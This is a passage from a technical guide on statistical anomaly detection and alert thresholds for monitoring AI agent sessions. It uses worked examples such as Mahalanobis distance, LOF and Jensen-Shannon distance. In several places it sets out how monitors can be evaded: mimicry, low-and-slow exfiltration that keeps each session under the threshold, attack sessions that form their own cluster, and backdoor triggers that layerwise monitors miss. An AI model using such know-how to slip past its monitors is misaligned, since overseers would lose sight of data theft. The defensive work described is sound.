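where *d* is the number of features. Both sessions now have a distance of √8, or 2.83.

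Many systems average over the features, as NIDES did with its *T*², instead of adding them up. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a study of attacks on critical infrastructure, compares the mean of the absolute z-scores with their root mean square, √(∑ *z*ᵢ² / *d*), on 65 sensor channels. If there are only four channels and each deviates by two standard deviations, both averages are 2. If one deviates by eight and the others not at all, the mean is still 2 but the root mean square is 4. The root mean square is therefore better at picking out a large change in a single feature.

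Averaging also makes scores comparable when the number of features differs. The agent monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures thousands of activations, the numbers inside the agent's language model, just before each action. It averages their distance from the mean of successful runs, which puts scores for large and small models on the same scale. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see its activations, but can average logged features the same way.

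Standardised distance needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, so it suits short histories. It works best when the features are unrelated. Calls and records are closely related, so the distance of 2.83 does not reflect an important difference between the two sessions.

### Mahalanobis distance

The 28-call session was probably a large batch, because it read ten records per call, as the agent normally does. The 12-call session read about 23 records per call, so its queries must have been much broader than usual. A hijacked agent might run such queries to copy the supplier list instead of looking up one invoice at a time. The cause could be harmless, such as a new database tool that returns more rows per call, but the session deserves attention even though neither its call count nor its record count is extreme.

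The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, takes the correlation into account. Its square is

*D*² = (*x* − *m*)′ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the column of the session's feature values and *m* is the column of baseline means. The prime turns a column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix *S*. For the invoice agent, the variances are 4² = 16 and 40² = 1,600, and the covariance is 0.9 × 4 × 40 = 144.

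With two features, the formula reduces to

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation. The 28-call session has *D*² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 4.2. The 12-call session has *D*² = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80.

| Session | *z* for calls | *z* for records | Standardised distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 calls, 280 records | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.2 |
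| 12 calls, 280 records | −2 | 2 | 2.83 | 80 |

If the features follow a normal distribution, about one in eight harmless sessions is at least as far from the baseline as the 28-call session, and almost none are as far from it as the 12-call session.

The value of 80 is the sum of two parts. The number of calls is two standard deviations below its mean, which contributes 2² = 4. Given the correlation, a session with 12 calls should read about 128 records, with a standard deviation of only about 17. This session read 280, about 8.7 of these smaller standard deviations above the expected number, which contributes the other 76.

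On the earlier baseline, where the correlation between the logarithms was 0.8, the session with four calls and 64 records has a *D*² of 10. The complicated invoice, with 16 calls and 64 records, has a *D*² of only 1.1.

An operator who already knows which features vary together can get a similar result from their ratio. In most sessions the agent reads about 9 to 11 records per call, so a z-score on this ratio would also flag the 12-call session. A covariance matrix is more useful when there are too many pairs of features to choose ratios by hand.

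The Mahalanobis distance works well when normal sessions form a single cloud, even a long and narrow one. It fails when an agent does several kinds of work, because the mean may then lie in the empty space between their clusters. It also requires a reliable estimate of *S*.

### Estimating the covariances from limited data

A covariance matrix estimated from a short history will, by chance, show very little variance in some combinations of features. Inverting the matrix gives those combinations large weights, so a harmless session that differs slightly in one of them can receive a huge score.

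For *d* normally distributed features and *n* past sessions, the average squared distance of a new harmless session is

(1 + 1/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*d* / (*n* − *d* − 2)

provided *n* is greater than *d* + 2. With 30 features and a perfectly known covariance matrix, the average would be 30.

| Past sessions | Average *D*² of those past sessions | Average *D*² of new harmless sessions |
|---:|---:|---:|
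| 40 | 29 | 150 |
| 100 | 30 | 44 |
| 300 | 30 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 31 |

The middle column shows a result that could mislead an operator. After 40 sessions, the detector appears to work when tested on the same sessions used to build its baseline, but new sessions score five times as high on average. Scoring each past session against a baseline built from all the others avoids this mistake.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use this leave-one-out method in a monitor for the internal states of language models. They calibrate the monitor on 200 clean examples, with one score per layer (28 to 48 layers, depending on the model), and consider the ordinary covariance matrix unreliable at that sample size. The formula above supports this, since with 48 normally distributed features and 200 examples, the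 average squared distance of a new harmless example would be 64 instead of 48.

Their remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

*S** = (1 − λ)*S* + λ*T*

*T* is the simpler matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 that estimates the best λ from the data. Their *T* has the average variance in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. λ tends to be larger when the estimated matrix is less reliable. The small constant that Shavit added to each diagonal entry has a similar effect, but the designer has to choose its size.

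If the operator standardises the features first, each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is 1 and shrinkage only weakens the correlations. The table shows the effect of shrinkage on the invoice agent's two sessions.

| λ | Correlation after shrinkage | *D*², 28 calls | *D*², 12 calls |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 4.7 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

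Even with a λ of 0.5, the 12-call session scores more than twice as high as the 28-call session. Shrinkage makes the detector less sensitive to odd combinations, but it also limits how much a combination can inflate the score just because it happened to vary little in the baseline. A combination with an estimated variance of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000 in *D*², and a λ of 0.1 reduces that to about 10.

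With a λ of 1, the matrix is diagonal and *D*² is the squared standardised distance. For 30 features, this requires 30 variances instead of 465 variances and covariances. After 40 sessions, a new harmless session would score about 32 on average instead of 150. But *D*² then counts related features repeatedly. If five features measure volume and each rise by three standard deviations, they add 5 × 9 = 45 to the score for what may be one large invoice.

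Min and colleagues use both approaches. A layer may have 4,096 activations, and a full covariance matrix would require more than eight million variances and covariances, so they use a diagonal matrix within each layer. They then combine the few dozen layer scores using a covariance matrix estimated with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. An operator of an agent platform could use a diagonal matrix for a new agent and add correlations as the agent's history grows.

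### Distance to the nearest past sessions

Methods that compare a new session with individual past sessions don't need normal behaviour to form a single cloud. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) scores each point by

*d*ₖ(*x*) = the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour

and reports the *n* points with the highest scores. Reporting a fixed number is convenient for analysts who can examine only so many sessions a day, although it produces alerts even on a day without intrusions.

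Suppose an agent both checks invoices and compiles reports, and has five stored sessions of each kind. The base-2 logarithms of the number of records read are 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 for the invoice checks (32 to 42 records) and 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 for the reports (512 to 8,192 records). The table scores three new sessions using the second-nearest stored session (*k* = 2).

| Records in the new session | log₂ records | Standard deviations from the overall mean | Distance to second-nearest session | Local outlier factor |
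|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 38 | 5.25 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 84 | 6.4 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 16,384 | 14 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The session with 84 records fits neither task, yet it is closer to the overall mean than a routine invoice check with 38 records is. Scoring each session by its distance to the second-nearest session corrects this error, but the largest report still scores highest, as the most unusual session, because reports are further apart from one another than invoice checks are.

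The local outlier factor (LOF) in the last column adjusts for such differences. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, argued that it is often more useful to measure how much of an outlier something is than to answer yes or no. Their method compares how crowded the area around a session is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. The calculation has three steps:

reach(*a*, *b*) = the larger of *d*ₖ(*b*) and the distance from *a* to *b*

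density(*a*) = 1 / (average reach from *a* to its *k* nearest sessions)

LOF(*a*) = (average density of those *k* sessions) / density(*a*)

Here *a* is the session being examined and *b* is one of its neighbours. The first step prevents very small distances from creating extreme densities. For the session with 84 records, the average reach is 1.05, so its density is about 0.95. Its two neighbours have a density of about 6.7, and 6.7/0.95 gives an LOF of 7.0. An LOF near 1 means that a session's area is about as crowded as its neighbours' areas.

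LOF is best for an agent whose tasks differ in how much they vary. However, the third row is a security concern because a session that read 16,384 records, twice as many as any before it, has an LOF of only 1.3. The score is this low because reports vary so much. An operator would still want a fixed limit on the number of records.

LOF values are also hard to interpret. A value of 2 might be unusual for one agent and ordinary for another, so operators can't choose a single limit for all agents. If a scheduled job produces many identical sessions, the distances between them are zero and their density becomes infinite. Merging identical sessions prevents this but discards how often each one occurred.

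### Distance to cluster centres

Clustering stores a few typical sessions instead of the whole history, and a new session's score is its distance from the closest centre:

distance = the smallest of ‖*x* − *m*₁‖, ‖*x* − *m*₂‖, …, ‖*x* − *m*_c‖

where *m*₁ to *m*_c are the centres of *c* clusters. Huang's k-means work at Salesforce used such centres to group whole agents, but the same calculation can compare sessions.

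In the example, the cluster centres are 5.2 for invoice checks and 11 for reports. The session with 84 records is 1.2 from the invoice-check centre, and the session with 16,384 records is 3 from the report centre. Dividing these distances by the clusters' standard deviations, 0.16 and 1.6, gives about 7.6 and 1.9. The smaller session is therefore more unusual for its type of work, which agrees with the LOF result. With several features, the operator can calculate a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster.

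This method works well for an agent with a few distinct tasks. It requires little storage and gives a readable explanation, such as "most like an invoice check, but with twice the usual records". The score depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster, it is the distance from the overall mean, and with as many clusters as stored sessions, it is the distance to the nearest session. Both extremes have the weaknesses described earlier.

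A thief who exports data ten times may also create a cluster. The eleventh export would then be close to that cluster's centre and receive a low anomaly score. Operators should examine small or recent clusters before accepting them as normal work.

### Jensen-Shannon distance between tool mixes

The measure *D*, introduced earlier for comparing tool mixes, has the same value whether an agent's extra calls go to a familiar tool or to one it has never used.

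The Jensen-Shannon distance does distinguish between these cases. Let *pᵢ* be the usual share of tool *i*, *qᵢ* its share in the new session, and *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2 the average of the two. The distance is

*J* = √(½ ∑ᵢ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ ∑ᵢ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*))

A term with a share of zero counts as zero. The number under the square root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence and *J* both range from 0 to 1, as *D* does.

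| Session | Database | Documents | E-mail | File upload | *D* | *J* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual mix | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| More e-mail | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| New tool | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Three database calls | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.49 |

*D* is 0.30 for both sessions, but *J* is higher for the one that uploads files than for the one with extra e-mail. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, also hardly separates them, at 0.22 for each. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* instead uses cosine distance to compare the meaning of a run's text with that of trusted runs.

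*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes other measures for agents, including a chi-squared statistic for tool frequencies and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the values passed to each tool. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the usual mix, ∑ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*), is infinite if the agent uses a tool outside that mix. *J* stays finite because *mᵢ* is never zero for a tool in either mix.

The method works best for gradual or large changes in how an agent does its job. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated an agent that had six permitted tools and slowly changed how often it used each one over 300 steps. Reading and querying fell from 72% of its first 50 calls to 26% of its last 50, while writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. No call broke a rule, so rule checks raised no alarm. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the starting mix was 0.15 for the first 50 calls and 0.24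 at the end. Fernandez describes those first 50 calls as closely matching the starting behaviour, so a score well above zero doesn't by itself mean that the agent has changed.

The main weakness of this method is short sessions. If calls are independent, an agent with the usual mix in the table makes only database calls in about 22% of three-call sessions. Those sessions have the highest *J* in the table, even though the agent is behaving normally. Shavit found AgentDojo runs of three to five calls too short for modelling behaviour, and joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. The detector that compared calls with the rest of the session did not score anything until the 20th event.

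*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends estimating how much of an observed difference could come from sampling. On an agent platform, the detector could simulate thousands of sessions of the same length from the usual mix and count how often their *J* is at least as high as the observed session's. With this mix and 50 independent calls, about 95% of harmless sessions have a *J* below 0.15.

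Both mixes must also use the same list of tools. In one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, a session with only unfamiliar tools became a row of zeros, as if it had made no calls. The platform needs to add new tools to the list, or at least count them under "other". Even with a complete list, *J* doesn't measure volume or order, so ten queries and 10,000 queries give the same value if the shares don't change.

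### Dilution by irrelevant features

Adding features could let a detector find more kinds of attack, but it can also make each attack harder to find. With *d* independent, normally distributed features, harmless sessions have an average *D*² of *d* and a standard deviation of √(2*d*). An intrusion that moves one feature by five standard deviations adds about 25 to the average regardless of *d*, so it stands out less from normal variation as *d* grows.

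| Features | Average harmless *D*² | Average with the five-deviation shift | Harmless sessions scoring at least that high |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 27 | 1 in 730,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 55 | 1 in 280 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 1 in 22 |

When a distance combines 100 features, a shift in one of them looks like the ordinary variation of the other 99, even if the same shift would be unmistakable with only two features. Nearest-neighbour distances have the same problem, because small random differences in many irrelevant features add up and hide the one that matters.

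Possible remedies are to keep fewer features, as the Salesforce team advises, or to record the largest single z-score alongside the total. With 100 features, only about one harmless session in 17,000 has any z-score beyond five, so the intrusion in the last row would be obvious again. Detecting an attack that changes many features slightly still requires the total. If all 100 features move by half a standard deviation, the total also rises by 25, but no single z-score stands out.

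Correlation between features changes these figures. In the invoice agent's baseline, a five-deviation shift in calls with no change in records adds 25/0.19, or about 132, because the two normally move together. An extra feature can therefore help if it is strongly correlated with the one the attacker changes.

Dilution also appeared when Min and colleagues combined the scores of all layers to detect backdoors they had installed. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. In one model, a single late layer separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), yet 10% of the attacks still succeeded. Min and colleagues attribute this to the combined score making too little use of that layer.

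### Which features caused the score

An analyst who sees only a score of 30 doesn't know where to look. The squared standardised distance is easy to break down, because each feature contributes its own *z*². Suppose the invoice agent reads 400 records in 24 calls and sends more outside e-mails than usual:

| Feature | *z* | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Records read | 5 | 25 | 83% |
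| Outside e-mails | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| Database calls | 1 | 1 | 3% |

The alert can then begin with the main reason: "This session read 400 records. This agent usually reads about 200, give or take 40." It should show the original counts as well as the z-scores, so a customer can check the claim without knowing statistics. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also breaks down by tool, and in the session with file uploads, the new tool accounts for about 80% of it.

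Mahalanobis distances are harder to explain because the features interact. One common method multiplies each feature's deviation by the matching entry of *S*⁻¹(*x* − *m*), and these products add up to *D*². For the 12-call session, the products are 40 for calls and 40 for records. From these, the analyst can see that both features matter, but not that their combination is unusual.

Contributions can be negative. In a session with 32 calls and 240 records, calls contribute 33 and records contribute −9, for a *D*² of 24. The record count lowers the score because it is somewhat high, which makes the large number of calls less surprising. The agent still read fewer records than expected for that many calls, but an analyst could easily take the −9 to mean that the record count is normal.

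Taking the features in order avoids negative contributions. For the 12-call session, calls contribute 4, and the records beyond what 12 calls would normally return contribute 76. The explanation would be that sessions with 12 calls usually read about 128 records, but this one read 280. The split depends on which feature comes first, so the operator should fix an order, such as the size of the job before the data it touched, though this becomes awkward with 30 features. An LLM that writes the explanation must be given the split as well as the total.

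This difficulty is a good reason to prefer simpler scores where they are accurate enough. *Beyond Resilience* kept standardised distance as its main measure because it is transparent and reproducible, and used a regularised Mahalanobis distance only to check that accounting for correlations didn't overturn the result. An agent platform could do the same and send analysts the sessions where the two scores disagree, such as the session with 12 calls.

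With nearest-neighbour methods, the closest past session is often the most useful explanation. *ProvAgent*, Yan and colleagues' system for ordinary computers, gives its LLM analyst the most similar known item and a group of harmless peers. It instructs the analyst not to call something an anomaly just because it differs from the similar item; the differing behaviour must also look suspicious.

### Unusual sessions and harmful ones

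All these distances measure how rare a session is, not how much harm it does. A session with 12 calls and 120 records has the same *D*² as one with 28 calls and 280 records, although it exposes less than half as much data. For features such as records read, an operator could set negative z-scores to zero so that below-average values don't increase the distance. This would also hide some problems, such as an agent that has stopped doing its job because an attacker has redirected it.

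Giving more weight to dangerous features brings the score closer to harm:

weighted distance = √(*w*₁*z*₁² + *w*₂*z*₂² + … + *w*_d*z*_d²)

A weight of 4 on reading confidential fields makes a change of two standard deviations count as much as an unweighted change of four. But the operator sets the weights by judgement, and they can't raise the score of a feature that hasn't deviated from its baseline.

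An attacker can evade anomaly detectors by making malicious activity resemble harmless operations, and *From Noise to Signal* cites research on these mimicry attacks. Some hijacks may look ordinary even when the attacker makes no effort to hide them. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a classifier trained on six summary features flagged 88% of full hijacks but only 8% of partial ones, a lower rate than the 10.5% for harmless sessions. The classifier was not a distance measure, and it was deliberately crude because its purpose was to check that the benchmark was not too easy. But a distance calculated from the same features would draw on little more information.

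Serious mistakes by agents can be just as hard to notice. In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied errors in teams of agents that solve puzzles. Detectors trained without labelled errors often had more trouble finding the errors that made a team fail its puzzle than those that did not, because such a step could look plausible on its own.

A thief with a clerk's password could ask the invoice agent for 240 supplier records in a session with 24 calls. Both counts are one standard deviation above the mean and in the usual proportion, so *D*² is about 1.1, compared with an average of 2 for harmless sessions. After 20 such sessions, the thief could have 4,800 records, with *D*² below that average in every session.

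## Setting the alert threshold

A distance measures how unusual a session is, and the operator decides how large that distance must be before an analyst reviews the session. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than alerts for intrusions.

### How rare intrusions reduce precision

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

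precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The term *br* is the share of all sessions that are intrusions and raise an alert, and (1 − *b*)*f* is the share that are harmless but raise an alert.

Suppose a platform handles one million sessions a day and ten of them are intrusions. A detector with 80% recall finds eight of the ten. The table shows how many false alerts it also raises.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
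|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 8 in a million | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 8 | 1 | 89% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than one alert in 100 is a real intrusion. Improving recall so that the detector found all ten intrusions at that rate would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1%.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small computer installation with one million audit records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With 70% recall, that share falls only to 58%, but with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2%. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the higher false-positive rate means 100 false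 alarms a day for at most two real ones.

Analysts may stop taking alarms seriously when too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but cited studies of power station and paper mill operators suggesting that most people lose faith in a warning system well before half of its alarms are false. Every anomaly-detector result Axelsson reviewed had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that Axelsson's warning still applied and that the field lacked a clear idea of what counts as a low rate.

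Part of the confusion is over what the detector scores. If 50,000 users produce the million sessions and the detector scores each user's whole day, ten intrusions on ten accounts give a base rate of 1 in 5,000. Half the alerts would then be real at a false-positive rate of 160 per million user-days, instead of 8 per million sessions. Both rates allow eight false alerts a day, so the task is no easier.

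A threshold chosen on test data with many attacks can be useless at a realistic base rate. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for teams of agents and sets its threshold by the F₁ score on validation sets in which half the logs contained failures. The average false-positive rate was about 27%, which would produce about 267,000 false alerts a day on the platform with a million sessions.

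### Cut-offs from a normal or chi-square model

The quickest way to choose a threshold is to assume a distribution for harmless sessions. If a feature is normally distributed and only high values matter, a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the mean flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above the mean flags 8 in a million.

For several normal features, the squared Mahalanobis distance *D*² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, provided the covariances are accurate. With two features, the share of harmless sessions above a threshold *t* is

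*e*^(−*t*/2)

so the thresholds for the same two rates are 13.8 and 23.5. The invoice agent's session with 12 calls and 280 records has a *D*² of 80 and would raise an alert at either threshold. The session with 28 calls has a *D*² of 4.2 and would not. With 30 features, the thresholds are about 60 and 76.

These cut-offs need no history beyond that in the baseline, but they rely on the model being accurate for extremely rare sessions. Suppose a feature actually follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. About 3.0% of its values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution, and an operator with a few hundred sessions would hardly notice the difference. But at a million sessions a day, a cut-off of 4.3 standard deviations above the mean would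 produce about 1,100 false alerts a day instead of the expected 8.

Without an assumption about the distribution, the mean and standard deviation give only a weak bound on the fraction of values beyond a threshold. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*k*² of values lie more than *k* standard deviations from the mean. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 8 in a million would require a threshold about 354 standard deviations from the mean.

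Separate rules for many features cause another problem. If each of 30 independent normal features has its own three-standard-deviation rule, with a false-positive rate of 0.27%, the share of harmless sessions that break at least one rule is

1 − 0.9973³⁰ ≈ 7.8%

or about 78,000 of the million sessions. To keep the total at 0.1%, the operator would have to widen each limit to about 4.15 standard deviations. Correlated features produce fewer flagged sessions in total because their false alarms tend to coincide. A single combined score such as *D*² avoids the problem, since the detector compares it with only one threshold.

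### Thresholds from past scores

The operator can set the threshold without modelling the distribution of scores. The detector scores a calibration set of harmless past sessions, and the operator picks the score that only the target share of them reached. With 10,000 sessions and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. This empirical quantile works for any distance, including nearest-neighbour distances and local outlier factors, whose values have no natural scale. The method requires calibration sessions that were not used to build the baseline.

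The false-positive rate is uncertain when few calibration scores are at or above the threshold. With *k* such scores, the real rate typically differs from the target by about 1/√*k* of the target, which is 32% for ten scores and 10% for 100. If operators set the threshold at the highest score from 999 calibration sessions, their real rates would average 0.1%, but about one operator in 20 would have a rate of 0.3% or more.

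A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it as

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the size of the calibration set. If four of 999 calibration sessions score at least as high as the new session, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector raises an alert when *p* is no greater than the false-positive rate the operator will accept.

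For a harmless session, the chance of an alert is then at most that rate, whatever distance the detector uses. This guarantee requires the calibration sessions and the new session to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this condition, and daily rhythms can too. The guarantee also doesn't cover recall, so a detector that measured something irrelevant could have valid p-values and still miss every intrusion.

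The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a strict threshold requires a long history. With 600 calibration sessions, about a month's work for one of the busier agents in the earlier example, the p-value can't fall below 0.17%. A rate of 8 in a million requires about 125,000 sessions, which this agent would take 17 years to accumulate. Leave-one-out scoring and the similar methods that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe use the same sessions for both the baseline and the calibration, which makes better use of a short history but weakens the guarantee.

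The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that results could be systematically wrong for a large share of users with "unlucky" calibration sets. An operator who uses one such set for months would repeat the same error every day. Their correction makes the p-values valid for, say, at least 90% of calibration sets, but it raises the p-values and so reduces recall.

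P-values can also show when a calibration set has gone out of date. One test that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each session by

ε*p*^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. One odd session therefore has a limited effect, while a long run of low p-values makes the score grow quickly. If behaviour has not changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. That limit doesn't strictly hold for p-values from a single fixed calibration set, so an operator should treat a high score as a reason to recalibrate rather than as proof of drift.

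### Extrapolating from the tail

An operator with several thousand past scores can estimate a threshold beyond the highest of them. According to extreme-value theory, the amounts by which values exceed a high cut-off *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide range of original distributions. After fitting this curve to the excesses, the operator can calculate the threshold for a target rate *q*:

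threshold = *u* + (β/ξ) × ((*qn*/*N*)^(−ξ) − 1)

Here *n* is the number of past scores and *N* is the number of those scores above *u*. The fitted parameters are β, the scale of the excesses, and ξ, which is larger for heavier tails.

Suppose a group of agents has 10,000 past scores, 500 of which are above 3, and β is 0.5. The threshold depends on ξ as follows:

| ξ | Threshold for 0.1% | Threshold for 8 in a million |
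|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (limit of the formula) | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 24.3 |

With 500 excesses and a true ξ of 0.2, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.05, so it could easily fall between 0.1 and 0.3. This range changes the threshold only modestly at a target of 0.1%, but at 8 in a million the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 24, and many intrusions might score between those values.

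*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that setting the cut-off *u* too high leaves few excesses and makes the estimate unstable, while setting it too low lets ordinary values distort the fit.

*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to streaming data, and one version also follows drift. Software libraries make it easy to use the method with little data. The default settings in Georgian's *Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold (SPOT)* start the tail at the 95% level and keep 2,000 points, which leaves about 100 excesses. In StreamAD, another library, the recommended starting sample is more than 100 points and the default is 300. If the tail starts at the 95% level, 300 points contain only 15 excesses, and the standard error of ξ would be about 0.3. Both libraries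 have a default target of 1 in 10,000, so their thresholds would be largely extrapolated.

### Limiting the share of false alerts

An operator may care more about what share of alerts are false than about what share of harmless sessions raise alerts. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alerts that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as the share of investigation effort wasted.

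The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged sessions that are false alarms, below a target α. It sorts the p-values of a batch of *m* sessions from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*. It then flags the *k* sessions with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 sessions, the target is 20%, and these are the five smallest p-values:

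| Rank *k* | p-value | Limit *k*α/*m* | Alert |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | No |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | No |

The procedure flags the first three sessions because the third is the last one within its limit. This includes the second session, even though it exceeds its own limit. The limits loosen as more sessions look suspicious, because each false alert then makes up a smaller share of all alerts. A fixed cut-off of 0.5% would have flagged all five sessions.

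All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set. This could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alerts that are false, below the target. This average doesn't limit the share of false alerts in a particular batch (*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, 2026). On a day without intrusions every alert is false, so a 20% target means that the procedure raises alerts on at most one such day in five, on average.

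The procedure suits a detector that scores sessions in overnight batches, as Salesforce's does. A detector that scores each session as it happens needs a sequential version, which is usually more conservative because the later p-values aren't available yet.

This method also needs a long history. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for the number of harmless examples needed to do about as well as if the distribution of harmless scores were known exactly:

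*n* ≈ *m* / (α*k*)

where *k* is the number of detectable intrusions in the batch. With a million sessions, a target of 50% and eight detectable intrusions, *n* is 250,000. With only one detectable intrusion it is two million.

With less history, the procedure may have to flag many sessions or none. In a demonstration on space shuttle sensor data, Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration points and a target of 20% false alerts. The procedure found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alerts were false. Its smallest possible p-value was about 1 in 1,000, so it had to flag at least 0.5% of the batch or nothing. On a platform that tests a million sessions a day as one batch, the same settings would produce either no alerts or at least about 5,000 a day.

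### Why one agent's history is rarely enough

The table compares the number of harmless sessions each method needs for two false-positive rates.

| Method | 0.1% | 8 in a million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal or chi-square model | No more than the baseline | No more than the baseline, but unreliable |
| Empirical quantile, with ten scores at or above the threshold | 10,000 | 1.25 million |
| Conformal p-value, bare minimum | 999 | 125,000 |
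| Extreme-value fit, with 500 excesses above the 95% level | 10,000 | 10,000, with a wide margin of error |

An agent with 600 sessions a month needs 17 months to reach 10,000 sessions, and a new model or tool would probably change its behaviour before then. For most agents, the operator can therefore either use the agent's own short history and make a strong assumption about the tail, or use a longer history from other agents.

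The operator can pool scores from many agents to set a threshold if the detector first scores each session against the baseline of the agent that ran it. A score of 4 then means about the same for an agent that reads 30 records as for one that reads 4,000. In one month, 2,000 agents with 600 sessions each provide 1.2 million scores.

Pooling assumes that the agents' scores have similar tails. This is doubtful for new agents, whose short baselines produce more extreme scores, so the operator should pool them separately. Even if a threshold from pooled scores gives the intended false-positive rate across the platform, the rate for individual agents can be too high or too low.

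Calibration sets this large can also contain unnoticed intrusions. If ten in every million sessions are intrusions, a set of 1.25 million contains about 12. The quantile method sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so if ten or more of these intrusions score higher than every harmless session, the threshold will be an intrusion's score and far too high. Analysts should therefore examine the highest-scoring sessions before the operator uses the set.

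### One threshold, many thresholds or a daily list

The operator next decides how to divide the alerts among agents. Suppose 900,000 of the million daily sessions come from agents with one narrow job and 100,000 from general assistants. Scores for harmless sessions are normally distributed around zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for the narrow agents and 1.5 for the assistants, whose work varies more than their baselines allow for. The operator can handle 30 false alerts a day.

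| | One global threshold | A threshold for each type of agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threshold, narrow agents | 5.15 | 4.0 |
| Threshold, assistants | 5.15 | 6.0 |
| False alerts, narrow agents | Fewer than 1 | 27 |
| False alerts, assistants | 30 | 3 |
| Intrusion scoring 4.5 on a narrow agent | Missed | Found |
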